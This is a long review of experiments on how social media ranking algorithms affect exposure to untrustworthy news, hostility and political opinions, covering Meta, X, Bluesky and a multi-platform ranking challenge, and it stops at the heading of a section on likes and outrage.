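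Facebook has never published the full list of its "break glass" measures. *We Know a Little About Meta's "Break Glass" Measures* (Jackson, 2024) describes 12 of them from a leaked congressional memo that Jackson helped to write. One measure ranked posts lower if Facebook's software flagged them as possible hate speech or incitement, and lower still if the software rated them more likely to be either. Facebook dropped this measure in early December 2020 and restored it after the attack on the US Capitol on 6 January 2021. Another measure, which ended on 30 November, ranked posts lower if they contained keywords about election fraud. Others did the same to publishers with poor scores for news quality.

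To estimate the effect of the emergency changes, Bagchi and colleagues used a separate Meta dataset on views of news links. They counted an outlet as untrustworthy if the ratings site Media Bias/Fact Check graded its factual reporting as mixed or worse. These outlets' share of news views was about 24 per cent lower from 3 November 2020 to 8 March 2021 than during the rest of the year the researchers examined. Guess and colleagues had found 40.9 per cent less untrustworthy content in the ranked feed than in the chronological one, and Bagchi and colleagues conclude that the changes may explain a considerable part of that gap.

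A rough calculation shows how large a part. Suppose the changes cut the untrustworthy share of the ranked feed by 24 per cent and did not affect the chronological feed. If they were in force throughout the experiment, the ordinary ranked feed would have had

0.591 / 0.76 ≈ 0.78

of the chronological feed's untrustworthy share, which is 22 per cent less. If they began on 3 November, and so covered 51 of the experiment's 91 days, the ordinary feed would have had about 32 per cent less. On these assumptions the criticism shrinks the result without reversing it. To reverse it, the changes would have had to cut untrustworthy content by more than 41 per cent if they applied throughout, or by more than 73 per cent if they began on 3 November.

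The assumptions are uncertain. Bagchi and colleagues note that they measured untrustworthy content differently from Guess and colleagues, and that a surge of false stories after the election may have masked some of the effect of the emergency changes. The changes may also have biased the finding on incivility, but in the other direction. If Facebook was ranking suspected hate speech lower for much of the experiment, its ordinary ranking probably amplified uncivil posts by more than 75 per cent.

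According to Jackson, Guess and colleagues stood by their methods and results and replied that they had always described the findings as more nuanced than Meta suggested. They had also acknowledged in their paper that a different ranking system might have led to different results. That caveat is fair, but it did not mention that the ranking system had changed during the experiment. It is unclear whether the academics could have dated each change, since most of the dates are still not public.

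If the emergency changes caused the 24 per cent fall, Facebook reduced its users' exposure to unreliable news by about a quarter without any change in what those users wanted. Jackson says the measures show that Meta could solve the problem of untrustworthy information if it optimised for news quality. But most of the exposure remained, and part of the fall may have come from people turning to mainstream outlets for election results.

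### Switching the algorithm on

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment run without X's cooperation, which was possible because X already lets users choose between a ranked and a chronological feed. The polling company YouGov recruited Americans who used X at least several times a month and randomly assigned them to one of the two feeds. Participants earned $2.50 for keeping to the assigned feed and returning for the final survey. The average participant spent seven weeks in the study between July and September 2023, and 4,965 people finished. About 85 per cent said they had kept to their feed always or most of the time. Among those whose browsers the researchers could check, 89 per cent were on the assigned feed.

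Before the experiment, 76 per cent of participants had used X's default ranked feed and 24 per cent had used the chronological one. Randomly assigning participants to a feed therefore tested the effect of switching the algorithm on among the 1,206 chronological-feed users and switching it off among the 3,759 ranked-feed users.

| | Began chronological, stayed | Began chronological, switched to ranked | Began ranked, stayed | Began ranked, switched to chronological |
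|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anti-Zelensky sentiment | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |
| Considers investigations of Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
| Republican policy priorities (average share) | 37.8% | 42.5% | 43.3% | 44.3% |
| Follows a conservative account | 8.0% | 11.7% | 9.8% | 10.0% |

All the differences between the first two columns are statistically significant, but none between the last two are. People who switched to the ranked feed became more likely to prioritize issues such as immigration, inflation and crime, to reject the criminal investigations of Donald Trump, and to think badly of Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky. After seven weeks, their answers resembled those of people who had been using the ranked feed all along. We would expect this if the ranked feed had once had the same effect on those users, but the two groups also differ in other ways.

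Gauthier and colleagues combined all the policy and current news questions into one index to avoid picking out chance results. Switching the algorithm on moved the index 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction (95 per cent confidence interval 0.04 to 0.21). Switching it off moved the index by 0.02, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The reported p-value implies an interval of roughly −0.03 to 0.06 for the effect of switching off, so the experiment had enough participants to rule out a full reversal, which would have been a change of −0.12.

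The separate index of partisanship and affective polarization did not change in either direction, with an estimate of −0.004 for switching the algorithm on. Participants changed some of their opinions without changing parties or becoming more hostile to the other side. Judith Möller, a communication researcher quoted in Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, calls the effects small but statistically significant and says the study does not show that media content can fundamentally alter political attitudes.

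The effect seems to have come from Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The sample was too small to establish that difference.

### What the ranked feed added and removed

To see what might have changed people's minds, the researchers offered participants a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. The extension collected 268,532 posts from each kind of feed. An AI model, Llama 3, labelled them by political leaning and type of account.

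| | Share of chronological feed | Share of ranked feed | Estimated relative change |
|---|---|---|---|
| News organisations | 26.7% | 11.3% | −58.1% |
| Political activists | 21.5% | 27.3% | +27.4% |
| Entertainment accounts | 42.4% | 51.6% | +21.5% |
| Conservative posts | 14.6% | 17.1% | +19.9% |
| Liberal posts | 32.0% | 33.0% | +3.1% |

Posts in X's ranked feed had on average 13,212 likes, compared with 2,781 in the chronological feed. News organisations' share of the feed fell by more than half, and posts from activists and entertainers replaced theirs. The ranking tilted the feed towards conservative posts compared with what the accounts people followed had posted, but it did not make most feeds conservative. Liberal posts were still nearly twice as common as conservative ones in the ranked feed, because 46 per cent of participants were Democrats and only 21 per cent were Republicans.

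The cause of that tilt is still unclear. Walter Quattrociocchi of Sapienza University of Rome argues in Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026) that the algorithm promotes whatever engages people, and that the most engaging political content in this setting happened to be conservative. If so, the change in opinion was a by-product of a system built to hold attention. The experiment can't confirm this, because it compared whole feeds without varying the scoring formula. It took place a few months after Musk's own posts had gained so much visibility on X, and Gauthier and colleagues caution that the effects may depend on an owner's preferences.

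The experiment adds to the debate over amplification and reflection by showing that a ranked feed can change whom people decide to follow. However, the researchers did not measure abuse or falsehood, and conservative opinions and posts by activists are not harmful content as defined here.

### Follow lists that outlast the feed

Gauthier and colleagues examined the follow lists of 2,387 participants after the experiment to see whether the ranked feed had affected whom they chose to follow. People who had switched to the ranked feed were more likely to follow conservative accounts (by 0.17 standard deviations), and conservative activists in particular (by 0.18), but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. People who had switched the algorithm off followed the same kinds of accounts as those who had left it on.

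The experiment observed the feedback loop that runs through the accounts people follow. The researchers looked at what each participant would have seen in the chronological feed at the end of the study. The share of posts from conservative accounts in that feed was 9.0 percentage points higher for people who had spent seven weeks with the ranked feed than for people who had stayed on the chronological one, a relative increase of 60 per cent. The two groups' chronological feeds had not differed in this way before the experiment. The estimate is imprecise, with an interval from 2.6 to 15.5 points, because only 599 people ran the extension at the end and most of them had begun on the ranked feed.

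The same figures show how quickly a chronological baseline can become unreliable. They imply that conservative accounts supplied about 15 per cent of the chronological feeds that ranking had not altered and 24 per cent of those it had. If a ranked feed also had 24 per cent, amplification would be 60 per cent measured against the unaltered feed but zero measured against the altered one, even though ranking had caused the alteration. Lum and Lazovich had produced this error in a simulation, and here seven weeks of ordinary use were enough to create the conditions for it.

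Users chose which accounts to follow from those X showed them. The ranked feed also raised the share of posts by liberal activists, from 12.9 to 16.1 per cent, but participants did not respond by following more of them. Because the experiment assigned feeds at random, though, participants' existing preferences can't explain the difference between the groups' follow lists.

It is less certain whether the new follows changed people's opinions. The researchers randomised which feed people saw, not which accounts they followed. The ranked feed showed participants more conservative posts throughout the seven weeks whether or not they followed anyone new, so the posts themselves may have changed opinions. No one in the experiment had the algorithm switched on and then off again. Long-standing users of the algorithm kept their follow lists and opinions after switching it off, and Gauthier and colleagues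 infer from this that its effects last. A direct test would switch the algorithm on for some users of the chronological feed, switch it off again, and survey them months later.

### Why switching off may not undo the effect

Removing a cause does not always remove its effect. Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025) illustrate this in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* with the language app Duolingo. If researchers asked long-time users to stop using the app for a week, the users would still be about as fluent at the end of it, but it would be absurd to conclude that Duolingo had taught them nothing. This is an example of hysteresis, in which a system's state depends on its history as well as on present conditions.

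Follow lists can produce hysteresis in a feed, but only under two conditions. Suppose there are 20 activist accounts that a user would follow if the feed showed them, and each week the ranked feed leads the user to follow a tenth of those still missing. After t weeks the user follows

F = 20 × (1 − 0.9ᵗ)

of them. Someone who has just switched the algorithm on follows about ten after seven weeks, compared with none for someone who stayed on the chronological feed. Someone who has used the ranked feed for two years already follows practically all 20. If that person switches it off and unfollows nobody, the number stays at 20, and it would also have been 20 with the algorithm on. An experiment would find a large effect in the first case and none in the second, although the algorithm is responsible for every one of those follows.

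The first condition is that people keep following the accounts they have followed, and the second is that long-standing users have run out of new ones to follow. If they were still adding accounts at the same rate, the experiment would find those who left the algorithm on following more accounts than those who switched it off. Gauthier and colleagues' data fit both conditions, since the follow lists of long-standing users were much the same whether or not they switched the algorithm off.

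The same reasoning applies to Meta's users in 2020, many of whom had used ranked feeds for years. Those feeds had partly shaped their networks of friends, pages and groups, which stayed in place when the order of posts changed. If switching the algorithm off has no measurable effect, then, the algorithm may never have had one, or its earlier effect may have persisted. Distinguishing between these explanations requires switching the ranking on for people who have never had it, and nobody has published such a test for Facebook.

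If every failure to find an effect counted as a sign that the effect had already happened, no experiment could count against the argument from hysteresis. In the X experiment, policy opinions changed when the algorithm was turned on, so hysteresis is a good explanation for why they didn't change back when it was turned off. Affective polarization did not change when the algorithm was turned on or off, so hysteresis can't explain that result. Seven weeks may be too short to change such a deep-seated attitude, although a later experiment that re-ranked posts inside X's feed did change it.

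The asymmetry could also come from differences between the two starting groups. The 24 per cent who began on the chronological feed had chosen it, since X shows the ranked feed by default. They were older, better educated and more often white than the others, used X more, and were more interested in hard news. People who choose to avoid an algorithm may react more strongly when they get one. The experiment randomised who switched within each starting group, so both effects are sound as measured, but the comparison between them is not randomised.

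Gauthier and colleagues tested this explanation by reweighting each group to match the other in age, education, race and other recorded traits, and the asymmetry remained. They also found that, among people who had not chosen the chronological feed, those whose traits made them likely to choose it did not respond more strongly than the others. But they accept that an unrecorded trait, such as a desire for control, could still be responsible. An experiment that assigned new users to one feed or the other would avoid this problem.

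Studies in which people leave a platform altogether can't isolate the effect of ranking, because people who leave Facebook, for example, also lose their friends' news and their groups. Gauthier and colleagues suggest that these studies sometimes find political effects because leaving cuts people off from the accounts they follow as well as from the ranking. The results are mixed. According to Bak-Coleman and colleagues, staying off Facebook reduced polarization in one experiment and increased animosity towards other groups in another. In the 2020 Meta project, six weeks away from Facebook before the election shifted reported votes away from Trump by an estimated 2.6 per cent, but the shift was not significant after correction for the number of outcomes tested.

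### Changing a few feeds in a large network

All of these experiments changed the feeds of a few thousand people on platforms with hundreds of millions of users. The users Twitter kept on a chronological feed and those in Meta's chronological group still saw what friends with ranked feeds had shared.

The gap between what such an experiment measures and what a new rule for everyone would do can be written down. Let Y(a, b) be a person's hostility towards the other party when their own feed is of type a and everyone else's is of type b, with R for ranked and C for chronological. Moving a whole society to chronological feeds would change hostility by

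Y(C, C) − Y(R, R) = [Y(C, R) − Y(R, R)] + [Y(C, C) − Y(C, R)]

The first bracket is the effect of changing one person's feed, which experiments on individuals estimate. The second is the effect on that person of everyone else's feed changing too, which those experiments cannot measure. Suppose hostility is 50 when everyone has a ranked feed, 50 when only one person switches to a chronological feed, and 40 when everyone switches. An experiment would find no effect, but a law requiring chronological feeds would reduce hostility by a fifth. The second bracket could equally be zero or have the opposite sign. It would include any change in what people post, since that depends on the audience that ranking gives them.

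Bak-Coleman and colleagues compare the problem to a power grid. If engineers raise demand at a few randomly chosen substations, the rest of the grid compensates and the lights stay on. If they raise it at a large number of substations, the whole grid fails, including the substations they left alone. Neither test would show a difference between the substations they changed and the rest.

Simulations can fill in the second bracket, but only by assumption. In the model of Italian Twitter by Pisani and colleagues, chronological feeds reduced the separation of audiences in 86 per cent of runs, even when only a random tenth of users had them. Two measures aimed at users' behaviour, short videos that warn people about manipulation and prompts to consider accuracy before sharing, left the separation almost unchanged. Changing what people saw had more effect in the model than changing how they responded,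 partly because the behavioural measures affected only posts from untrustworthy sources, while the chronological feed affected all posts.

Bak-Coleman and colleagues regard these limits as fundamental barriers to learning about society from experiments on individuals. They are right that the Meta results show very little about society as a whole, but many claims about ranked feeds are about individuals. For example, the Meta experiment is good evidence against the claim that three months of Facebook's ranking in 2020 made users measurably more hostile than a chronological feed would have.

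To estimate both brackets, researchers would have to randomise whole groups of connected people, so that each participant had the same kind of feed as their friends and family. Bak-Coleman and colleagues know of no experiment that has done this. Outsiders could not easily run one because they would have to recruit nearly everyone a participant knows, but a platform could assign the feeds itself.

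## Experiments with redesigned feeds

Some researchers build their own feeds rather than compare the ones platforms offer. They change a chosen aspect of the usual feed and give the new version to volunteers without the platform's help. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) compare the available methods in *Open Platform Field Experiments* and point out that each gives up some advantages to gain others.

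A browser extension can change a feed after the platform has ranked it. When a volunteer opens X, the extension intercepts the batch of ranked posts and sends it to the researchers' server, where a language model scores each post. The server returns the posts in a new order within a few seconds. This works on volunteers' real accounts and follow lists, but researchers can only rearrange what the platform has already picked or add posts they have found elsewhere. The extensions also don't work in phone apps. Simon Makin reports in Scientific American that one team is exploring a version that would.

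Bluesky, a smaller network that resembles Twitter, lets researchers control the whole ranking. It publishes every public post in a live stream, and anyone can use that stream to build a feed that users can make their default. Researchers can also build a copy of a site such as YouTube and invite people to use it, which gives them the most control, though the setting is the least natural.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

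In *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024, published in *Science* in 2025), Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used a browser extension to test one suspected cause of polarization. A language model checked each political post for eight attitudes, including hostility to the other party, support for political violence and opposition to cooperation between the parties. The researchers counted a post as hostile if it expressed at least four. Before they changed the feeds, hostile posts made up 10.6 per cent of all posts participants saw and about a third of the political posts.

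In the summer of 2024, 1,256 American X users completed the ten-day study. For the first three days, the extension did not change their feeds. For the next seven, it moved hostile posts far down the feed for some participants and added hostile posts for others. The added posts matched the participant's politics and came from other participants' feeds. Each of these two changes had its own control group. Participants rated their warmth towards the other party on a "feeling thermometer" and also reported their emotions, both on scales from 0 to 100.

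| | Hostile posts moved down | Hostile posts added |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure to hostile posts | −91.2% | +23.1% |
| Warmth towards the other party, after the experiment | +2.11 | −2.48 |
| Warmth towards the other party, asked within the feed | +3.24 | −2.56 |
| Anger, asked within the feed | −5.05 | +5.13 |
| Sadness, asked within the feed | −3.68 | +4.38 |

All the effects on feelings are statistically significant, and they run in opposite directions, which is good evidence that the posts caused them. Participants are unlikely to have produced these results by guessing what the experiment was about, because 74.2 per cent said they had noticed no effect on their experience of X. The survey after the experiment still showed the change in warmth, but not the changes in anger and sadness.

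The size of the effect is less certain. The 95 per cent confidence interval for the gain in warmth runs from 0.15 to 4.06 degrees. Removing nine tenths of the hostile posts also changed warmth by only about as much as adding a quarter more. If each post did equal damage, removal should have had about four times the effect. This discrepancy may be due to chance, or the added posts, which the researchers picked to match each person's politics, may have been unusually potent.

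### Three feeds on Bluesky

Brady and colleagues (2026), in *Redesigning algorithms to intervene on social norm misperceptions during a national election*, built entire ranking systems. They recruited 2,000 American Democrats and Republicans who already used Bluesky, and randomly gave each of them one of three feeds for eight weeks around the 2024 presidential election:

- The engagement feed imitated those of the large platforms. It started from the posts that had drawn the most engagement on Bluesky over the past day and week, found the ones most similar to posts the participant had liked, and ranked them by predicted engagement.
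- The chronological feed showed the newest posts first.
- The "diversified extremity" feed also ranked by predicted engagement, but it lowered political posts that were toxic or came from very frequent posters, and raised political posts that made reasoned points.

The team collected about 20 million posts and removed spam, sexual content and hate speech, so the experiment left out some of the worst material. Of the 2,000 participants, 1,475 completed the experiment.

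The engagement feed amplified moral outrage and political content most. Compared with the chronological feed, it raised both by roughly 37 per cent before the election and nearly 80 per cent after it, according to Northwestern University's *‘Diversifying’ social feeds cuts exposure to toxic content, preserves enjoyment*. The second figure may apply only to outrage, because notes on Fabio Giglietto's website about the article give 79.2 per cent for outrage after the election but 57.3 per cent for political content. The notes give a much lower figure for toxic posts, 13 to 17 per cent.

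The supplement to the article adds a second baseline, a sample of about 100,000 posts a day from the whole of Bluesky. The chronological feed closely matched this sample, so the engagement feed exaggerated outrage relative to both the chronological feed and the wider sample.

The engagement feed drew on the posts that Bluesky's users had reacted to most, so it could be said to reflect them as a whole. But it contained far more outrage than they had written or followed, and the extra outrage appeared only when the researchers chose to rank by reactions.

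### Perceptions and behaviour

After the election, participants with the engagement feed thought the two parties disliked each other more. On a 100-point scale, the difference was about 4.5 points for the other party's dislike of the participant's own party and about 3.5 points for the participant's own party's dislike of the other, according to the notes on Giglietto's site. Participants' own positions on six issues, including abortion and immigration, did not become more extreme.

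Other perceptions moved in a direction the researchers had not expected. Before the election, people with the engagement feed estimated the share of toxic political content on Bluesky to be 3.75 points lower than people with the chronological feed did, although their own feeds contained more of it. They also thought other users disapproved of toxic political posts more strongly, by about 5 points, so seeing more outrage had not led them to think it was normal. Northwestern University quotes Brady as saying that users "underestimated how inappropriate others found toxic posts", but the figures in the supplement indicate that users underestimated how tolerant others were.

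The engagement feed had no significant effect on what participants themselves posted, liked or shared. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because few participants engaged with such content. According to the notes, only 13.6 per cent ever engaged with a toxic post, and 5 per cent of participants produced three quarters of this engagement. In the published exchange with the journal's referees, Brady calculated that, for most kinds of content, the experiment ruled out only falls of more than about 50 to 70 per cent and rises of more than about 100 to 175 per cent. A secondary analysis found slightly more engagement with posts about social groups and slightly less with toxic posts.

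The experiment also could not test the poster loop, because other Bluesky users continued to see participants' posts through other feeds, so a participant who wrote a furious post gained no more readers than before.

### Limiting the influence of extreme users

The diversified extremity feed rests on the finding that a small number of very active people write a disproportionate share of toxic posts. Anyone who posted more than five times in 24 hours, roughly the most active 1 per cent, became less likely to appear near the top until the count restarted the next day. In a pilot on posts from May 2024, the team combined popularity and tone in one formula:

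score = ln(likes) × (0.965t + 1.02c) / (t + c)

where t is the probability that a reader would call the post toxic and c the probability that a reader would call it constructive. The logarithm stops very popular posts from overwhelming the rest. A purely toxic post with 1,000 likes scores 6.67, and a purely constructive one needs only about 690 likes to match it. That modest handicap was enough to reduce toxic posts from 4.3 to 2.8 per cent of the top 250, close to the 2.9 per cent found across Bluesky.

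In the experiment, the redesigned feed had less moral outrage, toxic content and political content than the engagement feed. It reduced posts about social groups, morality or emotion by only 6 to 7 per cent overall, according to the notes. Participants with the redesigned feed judged other people's tolerance of toxic posts more accurately, but their estimates of how much the parties disliked each other did not change significantly. After the election, they enjoyed Bluesky more than participants with the engagement feed did.

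One referee objected that finding less toxicity in a feed designed to reduce it is closer to checking that the feed works than to making a discovery. Brady replied that moral and emotional posts need not be toxic, so showing fewer of them would not necessarily reduce toxicity. The reply is fair, and one result supports it by showing that a ranking doesn't always do what its designers intend. The redesigned feed contained slightly less constructive content than the engagement feed, although its formula rewarded such content. Brady traced this to two causes. About a tenth of the posts that the software labelled constructive also expressed moral outrage, which the engagement feed promoted. Very frequent posters also wrote more reasoned arguments and more abuse than other people, so limiting their reach removed some of both.

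### Five rankings on three platforms

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) reports the longest of these experiments, which also had the most participants. The team invited researchers to propose better rankings, chose three entries and added two of their own. They tested all five with a browser extension that changed Facebook, Reddit and X feeds at the same time. The experiment included 9,386 American adults and ran for six months from September 2024, though three of the rankings started late because of technical delays.

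| Ranking | What it did | Effect on affective polarization |
|---|---|---|
| Uprank Bridging | Raised posts that showed compassion, curiosity or reasoning | Not significant |
| Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic | Did the same, and lowered insults, attacks on identity and moral outrage | −0.042 SD |
| Challenging Stereotypes | Replaced political posts with ones in which liberals or conservatives defied expectations | Not significant |
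| Diverse Approval | Replaced political posts with ones likely to interest both Republicans and Democrats | Not significant |
| Add News | Added news from 95 credible outlets across the political spectrum, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044 SD |

Across the five rankings, affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations (SD). The gap between people's warmth towards their own party and towards the other narrowed by an average of 1.5 degrees, as people felt warmer towards the other party and cooler towards their own. The estimated effect was a reduction in polarization for all five rankings, but the differences between them were too small to show which works best. The average effect was barely statistically significant by the usual standard, and polarization was one of ten main outcomes, so the result needs to be replicated.

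The researchers found no significant effect on well-being, knowledge of the news, empathy with the other side or support for political violence. Even the ranking that added news didn't detectably improve people's knowledge of it. Participants reported slightly worse experiences on the platforms, by 0.038 SD. The Add News and Challenging Stereotypes rankings caused most of that decline. Both put posts from unfamiliar accounts into people's feeds, and news about politics can be unpleasant to read.

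### A copy of YouTube

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) built a site that resembled YouTube and varied whether its recommendations were politically slanted. Slanted recommendations had only limited effects on political attitudes. This is evidence against the idea that a short run of one-sided recommendations is enough to change people's minds, but not against slower effects over months or years. Stray and colleagues regard experiments on simulated platforms as inconclusive because people may behave differently on real ones.

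Liu's team varied the political slant of videos, and Piccardi's team varied the hostility of posts. People may absorb hostility from a feed more readily than they absorb arguments. That would also fit the Bluesky result, in which outrage changed how people saw the parties but not their positions on issues.

### Effects on one scale

The feeling thermometer allows a rough comparison. The table adds two results that Stray and colleagues cite. One is from an experiment by Levy (2021) in which Facebook users subscribed to news outlets from the opposing political side. The other is from a review of exercises meant to reduce hostility, such as conversations, adverts and quizzes.

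| Change | Reduction in hostility, in degrees |
|---|---|
| Hostile posts moved down on X | 2.1 |
| Hostile posts added on X | −2.5 |
| Average of five rankings on three platforms | 1.5 |
| Subscribing to the other side's news on Facebook | 0.96 |
| Exercises outside the feed, on average | 5.4 |

Piccardi's figures cover only warmth towards the other party, whereas the 1.5 degrees also includes some cooling towards people's own party. The effects of the exercises tend to wear off, while a platform can keep a new ranking in place indefinitely.

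The gap between the parties in the United States has grown by about 0.6 degrees a year over four decades, so 1.5 degrees amounts to two and a half years of growth. This comparison makes a small effect sound large. In a group of 100 people ranked by affective polarization, a change of 0.027 SD would move the middle person by about one place.

Meta's 2020 experiment with like-minded sources could not have detected an effect that small, because it could rule out only effects of 0.12 SD or more. The null results on Meta's platforms therefore don't conflict with these later ones. The Prosocial Ranking Challenge's *It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement* offers another explanation, that Meta's academic partners tested different changes. Both explanations may be right.

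### Estimating the harm of present feeds

The choice of how to rank posts has measurable effects. When researchers changed the order of posts, similar people on the same platforms saw different content and felt differently about their opponents.

A better feed may remove hostility that present feeds did not cause. Polarization fell when the researchers added news to people's feeds, but Facebook's ranking may only have failed to reduce polarization rather than raised it.

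Piccardi's experiment comes closer to measuring harm because it removed posts that X had chosen to show. But a chronological feed would have contained some of those posts too. Morosini and colleagues, who ran AI-operated accounts on X in November 2024, found that ranking amplified polarizing posts by about 32 per cent. If that figure applied to Piccardi's hostile posts, undoing the amplification would remove about a quarter of them. One half of Piccardi's experiment removed 91 per cent of hostile posts, and scaling down its effect gives a gain in warmth of about 0.6 degrees. The other half added 23 per cent, and scaling up its effect gives about 3.5 degrees. These estimates of the harm done by X's ranking differ sixfold, and neither allows for differences in how the studies define a hostile post.

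Stray and colleagues expect larger effects if a platform adopted their rankings for everyone. Their extension could not change what people saw on phones, where most use takes place. People who become less polarized may also share less polarizing posts, and politicians and journalists might adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive writing. These reasons are plausible, but the experiment did not test them. Posters might, however, also learn to imitate whatever the software rates as constructive. The evidence is also largely American and comes from an election year, when feeds contain more politics than usual.

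### Does a less harmful feed cost engagement?

A company that ranks by engagement should expect to lose some if it ranks by anything else, but the loss may be small at first. Suppose a platform subtracts a small penalty from the score of every hostile post. The penalty changes the order only where a hostile post and a calm one had nearly equal scores, so each swap loses little engagement. Doubling the penalty roughly doubles both the number of swaps and the average engagement lost per swap. The reduction in hostile exposure therefore doubles, while the engagement lost quadruples. If a small penalty removes 5 per cent of hostile exposure and reduces engagement by 0.04 per cent, a penalty ten times as large would remove 50 per cent and reduce engagement by 4 per cent. This reasoning assumes that the platform's predictions are accurate and that engagement is its only goal.

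The experiments mostly found that modest changes to a feed have little effect on how much time people spend on a platform. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, the new rankings reduced active time by about 22 seconds a day on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit, but increased it by about 19 seconds on X. Diverse Approval was the exception on X, where it reduced the time people spent.

Stray and colleagues conclude that some platforms are not on the Pareto frontier, the set of designs in which any further gain for society means a loss for the company. The increase in time spent on X supports this, but the extension measured only desktop use, so some of the extra time may have replaced time on phones. Each participant's feeds also changed on all three platforms at once, so the fall in polarization may have come from Facebook while the extra time came from X.

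Piccardi and colleagues found no significant change in engagement either, but the differences in likes and reposts all pointed towards a trade-off between reducing hostility and maintaining engagement. People who saw fewer hostile posts liked 4.15 per cent of posts, compared with 4.96 per cent in the control group, and reposted 0.46 per cent, compared with 0.74 per cent. People who saw more hostile posts liked and reposted at higher rates than the control group. A study of this size can easily miss losses that would worry a company with hundreds of millions of users. However, hostile political posts drew no more engagement than moderate political ones, so a platform might be able to replace hostile posts with moderate ones with little loss of engagement.

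The three groups in the Bluesky experiment logged in about equally often, but this is weaker evidence about engagement than it seems, because the researchers required everyone to log in twice a day and to post or react at least three times a week. The rise in enjoyment is better evidence, because those requirements applied only to activity. In the Challenge, by contrast, people's experiences got slightly worse. A feed that reduces hostility can be more or less pleasant than the one it replaces, and whether users or the company end up worse off depends on the design. The design that both raised bridging posts and lowered toxic ones did best, since it reduced polarization without a significant decline in reported experience.

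The University of Copenhagen's *Alternative SoMe algorithms can help users form more accurate and less polarized beliefs* describes an experiment in which Jason Burton and colleagues made simple changes to how a system selected content, which affected the beliefs people formed. Burton says the result challenges the idea that engagement-driven social media is the only viable model. The team expects platforms to hesitate to adopt an alternative if it threatens their income, and suggests regulation may be necessary.

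### Feeds that users choose

MySky lets Bluesky users inspect and adjust their own feed ranking without waiting for the company. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) describes the feed as the culmination of years of work on the Challenge and elsewhere. MySky collects posts from accounts the user follows, posts those accounts liked, posts on familiar topics and popular posts, then assesses how constructive each one is. An angry post can count as constructive if it helps people relate across a disagreement. *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (Tech and Social Cohesion, 2026) reports that more than 60,000 people were using MySky by the end of August 2026.

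Such controls only help if people can notice their effects. In two experiments with 141 and 250 people, *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* showed participants their own X feed in its original order and in an order based on values they had chosen, without saying which was which. People could tell the two apart, but doing so became harder as they combined more values.

Someone who enjoys political fights has little reason to install a constructive feed, so voluntary feeds will probably do least for the users who see the most hostility.

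## Studies that follow the loop over time

The redesigned Bluesky feeds did not change participants' own posting, but that experiment could not test the poster loop. The loop requires two effects in sequence. The system's output must change what people do, and their changed behaviour must then alter what the system shows later. To test for it, researchers have to track what happens after people react to a ranking. Several teams have measured one of these effects, and a few have measured both.

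### Hit songs in eight parallel worlds

The popularity loop is the easiest to run from start to finish, because ranking by popularity requires only a counter. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built a website where 14,341 people, most of them recruited through a site for teenagers, could listen to, rate and download 48 songs by unknown bands. One group saw only the names of the bands and songs. The site randomly assigned everyone else to one of eight "worlds", where they also saw how many times earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with zero downloads.

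A simple case shows why worlds that start out identical might end up different. Suppose two equally good songs start with one download each, and each new visitor picks a song with a probability equal to its share of downloads so far. After thousands of visitors, the first song's share is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 100 per cent, and its share in two such worlds will differ by 33 percentage points on average. If visitors ignored the counts and chose at random, both songs would end up near 50 per cent in every world.

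The researchers measured a song's unpredictability as

u = average of |mⱼ − mₖ|

where mⱼ and mₖ are the song's shares of all downloads in worlds j and k, and the average covers all 28 pairs of worlds. Shares differed more between the worlds than between random halves of the group that saw no counts. All eight worlds were also more unequal than that group, with bigger hits and bigger flops.

One version of the experiment showed each visitor the songs in a grid in random order. The other listed them in a column with the most downloaded at the top, which is a simple ranking algorithm, and both inequality and unpredictability were greater in that version. A song's quality, measured by its popularity among people who saw no download counts, only loosely limited its success. The best songs never did badly and the worst never became big hits, but songs in between could finish almost anywhere.

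The loop was complete in this study, though on an artificial music site. Each download changed the numbers that the next visitor saw, and in the ranked version it could also change the order. One audience produced eight different charts, which counts against the view that rankings only reflect what users do. It does not show that popularity ranking favours harmful content. Luck helps a calm post as often as a hostile one, so hostile posts gain from this loop only if something gives them an early lead, such as extra credit for the reactions they attract. D'Ignazi and colleagues gave that kind of credit in their news lists, and the loop promoted articles from the political extremes.

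Gaffney and colleagues (2026), in *A Parallel-World Experiment on Ranking Rules, Quality Allocation, Concentration, and Path Dependence*, registered a trial that applies the method to a working news feed on Bluesky. They plan to divide about 9,000 users into nine groups, with three parallel worlds for each of three ranking rules. The rule closest to the existing one counts reactions. The other two divide reactions by the number of times the feed has shown the post. A post with 100 likes from 10,000 views ranks above one with 20 likes from 400 views if likes are counted, but below it if they are divided by views, because its rate is 1 per cent rather than 5. Dividing by views therefore makes it harder for a post to stay at the top just because it was already there.

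The team measures a post's quality by its like rate in a separate chronological feed. This rate is unreliable when few people have seen the post, so the team pulls it towards the average by adding ten imaginary views at the average rate. If the average is 2 per cent, a post with 3 likes from 10 views scores 3.2/20, or 16 per cent, instead of 30 per cent.

In May 2026 the team expected the new rules to make success more predictable. By June its central hypothesis was that rules that spread attention more evenly may make success more arbitrary, because a rule that responds quickly to a few early reactions also responds to luck. The team scheduled the test for 23 June to 23 September and the end of the trial for March 2027, so results are still to come. The worlds are less separate than those in the music experiment because users in all nine groups see the same public like counts.

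### Likes and shares that teach outrage

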